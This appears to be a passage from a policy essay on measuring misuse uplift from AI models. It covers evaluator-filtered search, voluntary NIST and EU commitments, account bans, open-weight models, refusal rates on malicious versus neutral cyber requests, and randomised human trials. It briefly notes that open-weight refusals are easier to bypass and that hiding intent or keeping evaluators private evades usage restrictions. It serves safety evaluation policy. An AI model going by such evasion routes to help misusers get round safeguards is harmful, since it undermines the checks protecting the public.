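Two of the institute's other suggestions need more care when users can test outputs. The first is to begin with automated tests that take little effort to run and may indicate that a model lacks a dangerous capability. This works well if the test is much easier than the harmful task and the model still fails it many times. A few failures at a hard task are much weaker evidence. The second suggestion is to treat weak performance on one step as a strong sign that the model would do badly at the whole task. This is reasonable unless the user can check that step separately, as in the earlier five-stage example.

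NIST describes these practices as voluntary. Its newer guidance on automated tests, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, was still a draft in early 2026, open for comment until March 31.

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* goes further on resources. It is part of a voluntary code that developers of the most advanced models can follow to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Developers who sign it agree that their testers will be at least as skilled at getting results from a model as relevant misusers would be. They also agree to adapt the computing used per answer, the tools and the surrounding software, and to give testers enough computing for long runs, parallel runs and repeats. These commitments cover most of what a test for filtered uplift needs, but the developer still decides how many attempts are enough.

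The code may miss some risks from cheap models. A developer can avoid an outside evaluation of a new model by treating it as "similarly safe" to an older one, if its scores on simple benchmarks are no higher and some other conditions hold. But if the new model has the same success rate at a tenth of the price, the cost per success falls by up to nine-tenths when checking is nearly free. A large fall in price could rule out "similarly safe" treatment, because the developer must also know of no other reasonable grounds to think the risk has materially increased. The experts who led the drafting also assumed that these rules would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, and a weaker model from another company could still be enough for someone with a good evaluator.

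According to Vaccaro and colleagues, OpenAI has promised to track whether its models give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" with biological threats, and Anthropic has promised to track whether its models "significantly help" people to use weapons of mass destruction. Both phrases describe uplift, which is the right quantity to measure, but testers still have to choose the tasks, the evaluator and the number of attempts. Vaccaro and colleagues find that companies make these choices so differently that nobody can properly compare their results.

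### Restrictions on use

A company that runs a model on its own servers can also refuse harmful requests. Google Cloud's restrictions on AlphaEvolve cover attempts to get around encryption or authentication. They also cover malicious security research, which includes writing scripts that exploit vulnerabilities automatically and software intended to disrupt systems without permission.

Such restrictions may work better against a long search than against a single question. Suppose each request has a one in a thousand chance of getting the user's account banned. Someone who needs one answer will almost certainly get it, but someone who needs a thousand candidates has a 63% chance of being banned along the way, even if they check every candidate in private.

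However, the company has to recognise the purpose of a request, and often it can't. For *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) wrote 100 requests for help with techniques that real attackers use. Each had a neutral version and a version that revealed the malicious intent. Three leading models of 2024 answered 64% to 81% of the openly malicious versions and 90% to 99% of the neutral ones. Refusing the neutral requests would have turned away many legitimate users, such as system administrators. AlphaEvolve's customers can make their purpose even harder to recognise by keeping the evaluator on their own machines.

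These restrictions don't apply to someone who uses an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. The developer has no account to ban and can't see what the user asks. Lukošiūtė and Swanda add that the refusals built into such models are easier to bypass. Someone could run one of the open-source systems similar to AlphaEvolve with an open-weight model, and no company could stop the search.

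Mistakes about open-weight models are also hard to correct. The U.S. AI Safety Institute warns that a developer has very few ways to take back a model once many people have copies. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can add safeguards or withdraw it if it turns out to be more useful to misusers than expected. Clymer and colleagues designed their safeguards argument for models hosted this way and exclude open-weight models.

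The inability argument for an open-weight model therefore has to hold for years. Computing will probably become cheaper, and people may write better search software for the same model. Both would lower the cost per success. The institute suggests leaving a safety margin for such improvements, and a larger one for risks that are more severe or less certain. If a success costs at least $10,000 today and the developer expects a tenfold fall, the argument should still hold at $1,000.

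### When tests overstate the risk

A low score can make a model look safer than it is, but Lukošiūtė and Swanda argue that capability tests often make models look more dangerous than they are. In their experiment, the models correctly answered between 33% and 55% of the neutral requests. Lukošiūtė and Swanda judged the risk from this kind of help to be only moderate, because it made known techniques somewhat faster to learn and use, but an attacker still needed technical knowledge and couldn't greatly increase the number of attacks.

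Their other example is phishing, in which attackers send deceptive messages to steal passwords or money. The FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable increase in phishing in 2023, even though ChatGPT had appeared in late 2022 and language models can write such messages well and cheaply. Another group's count fell sharply that year after a provider of free web addresses shut down. Lukošiūtė and Swanda suggest that writing the messages was probably not what limited the attackers.

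Filtered uplift has the same limit. Using an evaluator to select the best of a thousand messages helps an attacker little if the main difficulty is finding somewhere to host a fake website, or if existing tools already work well enough. Lukošiūtė and Swanda therefore call for tests that compare models with those tools and include economic measures, and a test of filtered uplift should do much the same.

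Their evidence is about models from 2024 that answered individual questions, and they warn that more capable or more automated systems could change the picture. They also acknowledge the objection that nobody can reliably predict which abilities will become dangerous, so it may be wise to track many of them as an early warning. Their argument is a good reason not to treat a high score as proof of danger, but it doesn't support inferring safety from a low score, which also leaves out what the user can check and what the alternatives require.

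### Trials with people

The most direct way to measure uplift is a randomised trial with people. It includes many obstacles that automated tests leave out, such as confusion, poor technique and giving up too early.

The results depend heavily on what counts as success. CSIS describes a biology study in which non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol, compared with people who had only the internet. If 10% of people would succeed without the model, about 34% would succeed with it. But in the laboratory trial with 153 novices, having a model made no significant difference to how many completed the core tasks. Completing laboratory work is a much harder test than writing a plan that looks right to a reader.

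Trials also need many participants. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend trials large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would be a safety concern, such as a fivefold increase. If 5% of people succeed without the model, detecting a rise to 25% takes about 76 people in each group, roughly as many as the laboratory trial had, and detecting a rise to 10% takes about 715.

For the same reason, "no significant difference" does not establish safety. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out any effect larger than a limit chosen in advance. The laboratory trial's plausible range for a typical task, 0.7 to 2.6, is well below a limit of five but extends above a limit of two, so the conclusion depends on how much uplift would be dangerous.

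Even in a large trial, the participants may not represent real misusers. Goemans and colleagues point out that volunteers may lack an attacker's motivation and face different practical constraints. They also note that a skilled person could build an agent around the model and get more from it than people who only chat with it. A trial in which participants chat with a model for a few hours therefore can't rule out uplift from an automated search that makes thousands of attempts. Ruling that out requires a separate test, or participants with the time, money and software to run such a search.

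Large trials can take months, while developers release new models much more often. Vaccaro and colleagues propose using past trial results to predict each new model's uplift from its benchmark scores. Developers would then run new trials as occasional checks, or when the predicted uplift crosses a preset limit. For tasks with a cheap evaluator, cost per success would be a better basis for predicting uplift than the score on a single attempt, because two models with the same score can differ greatly in price.
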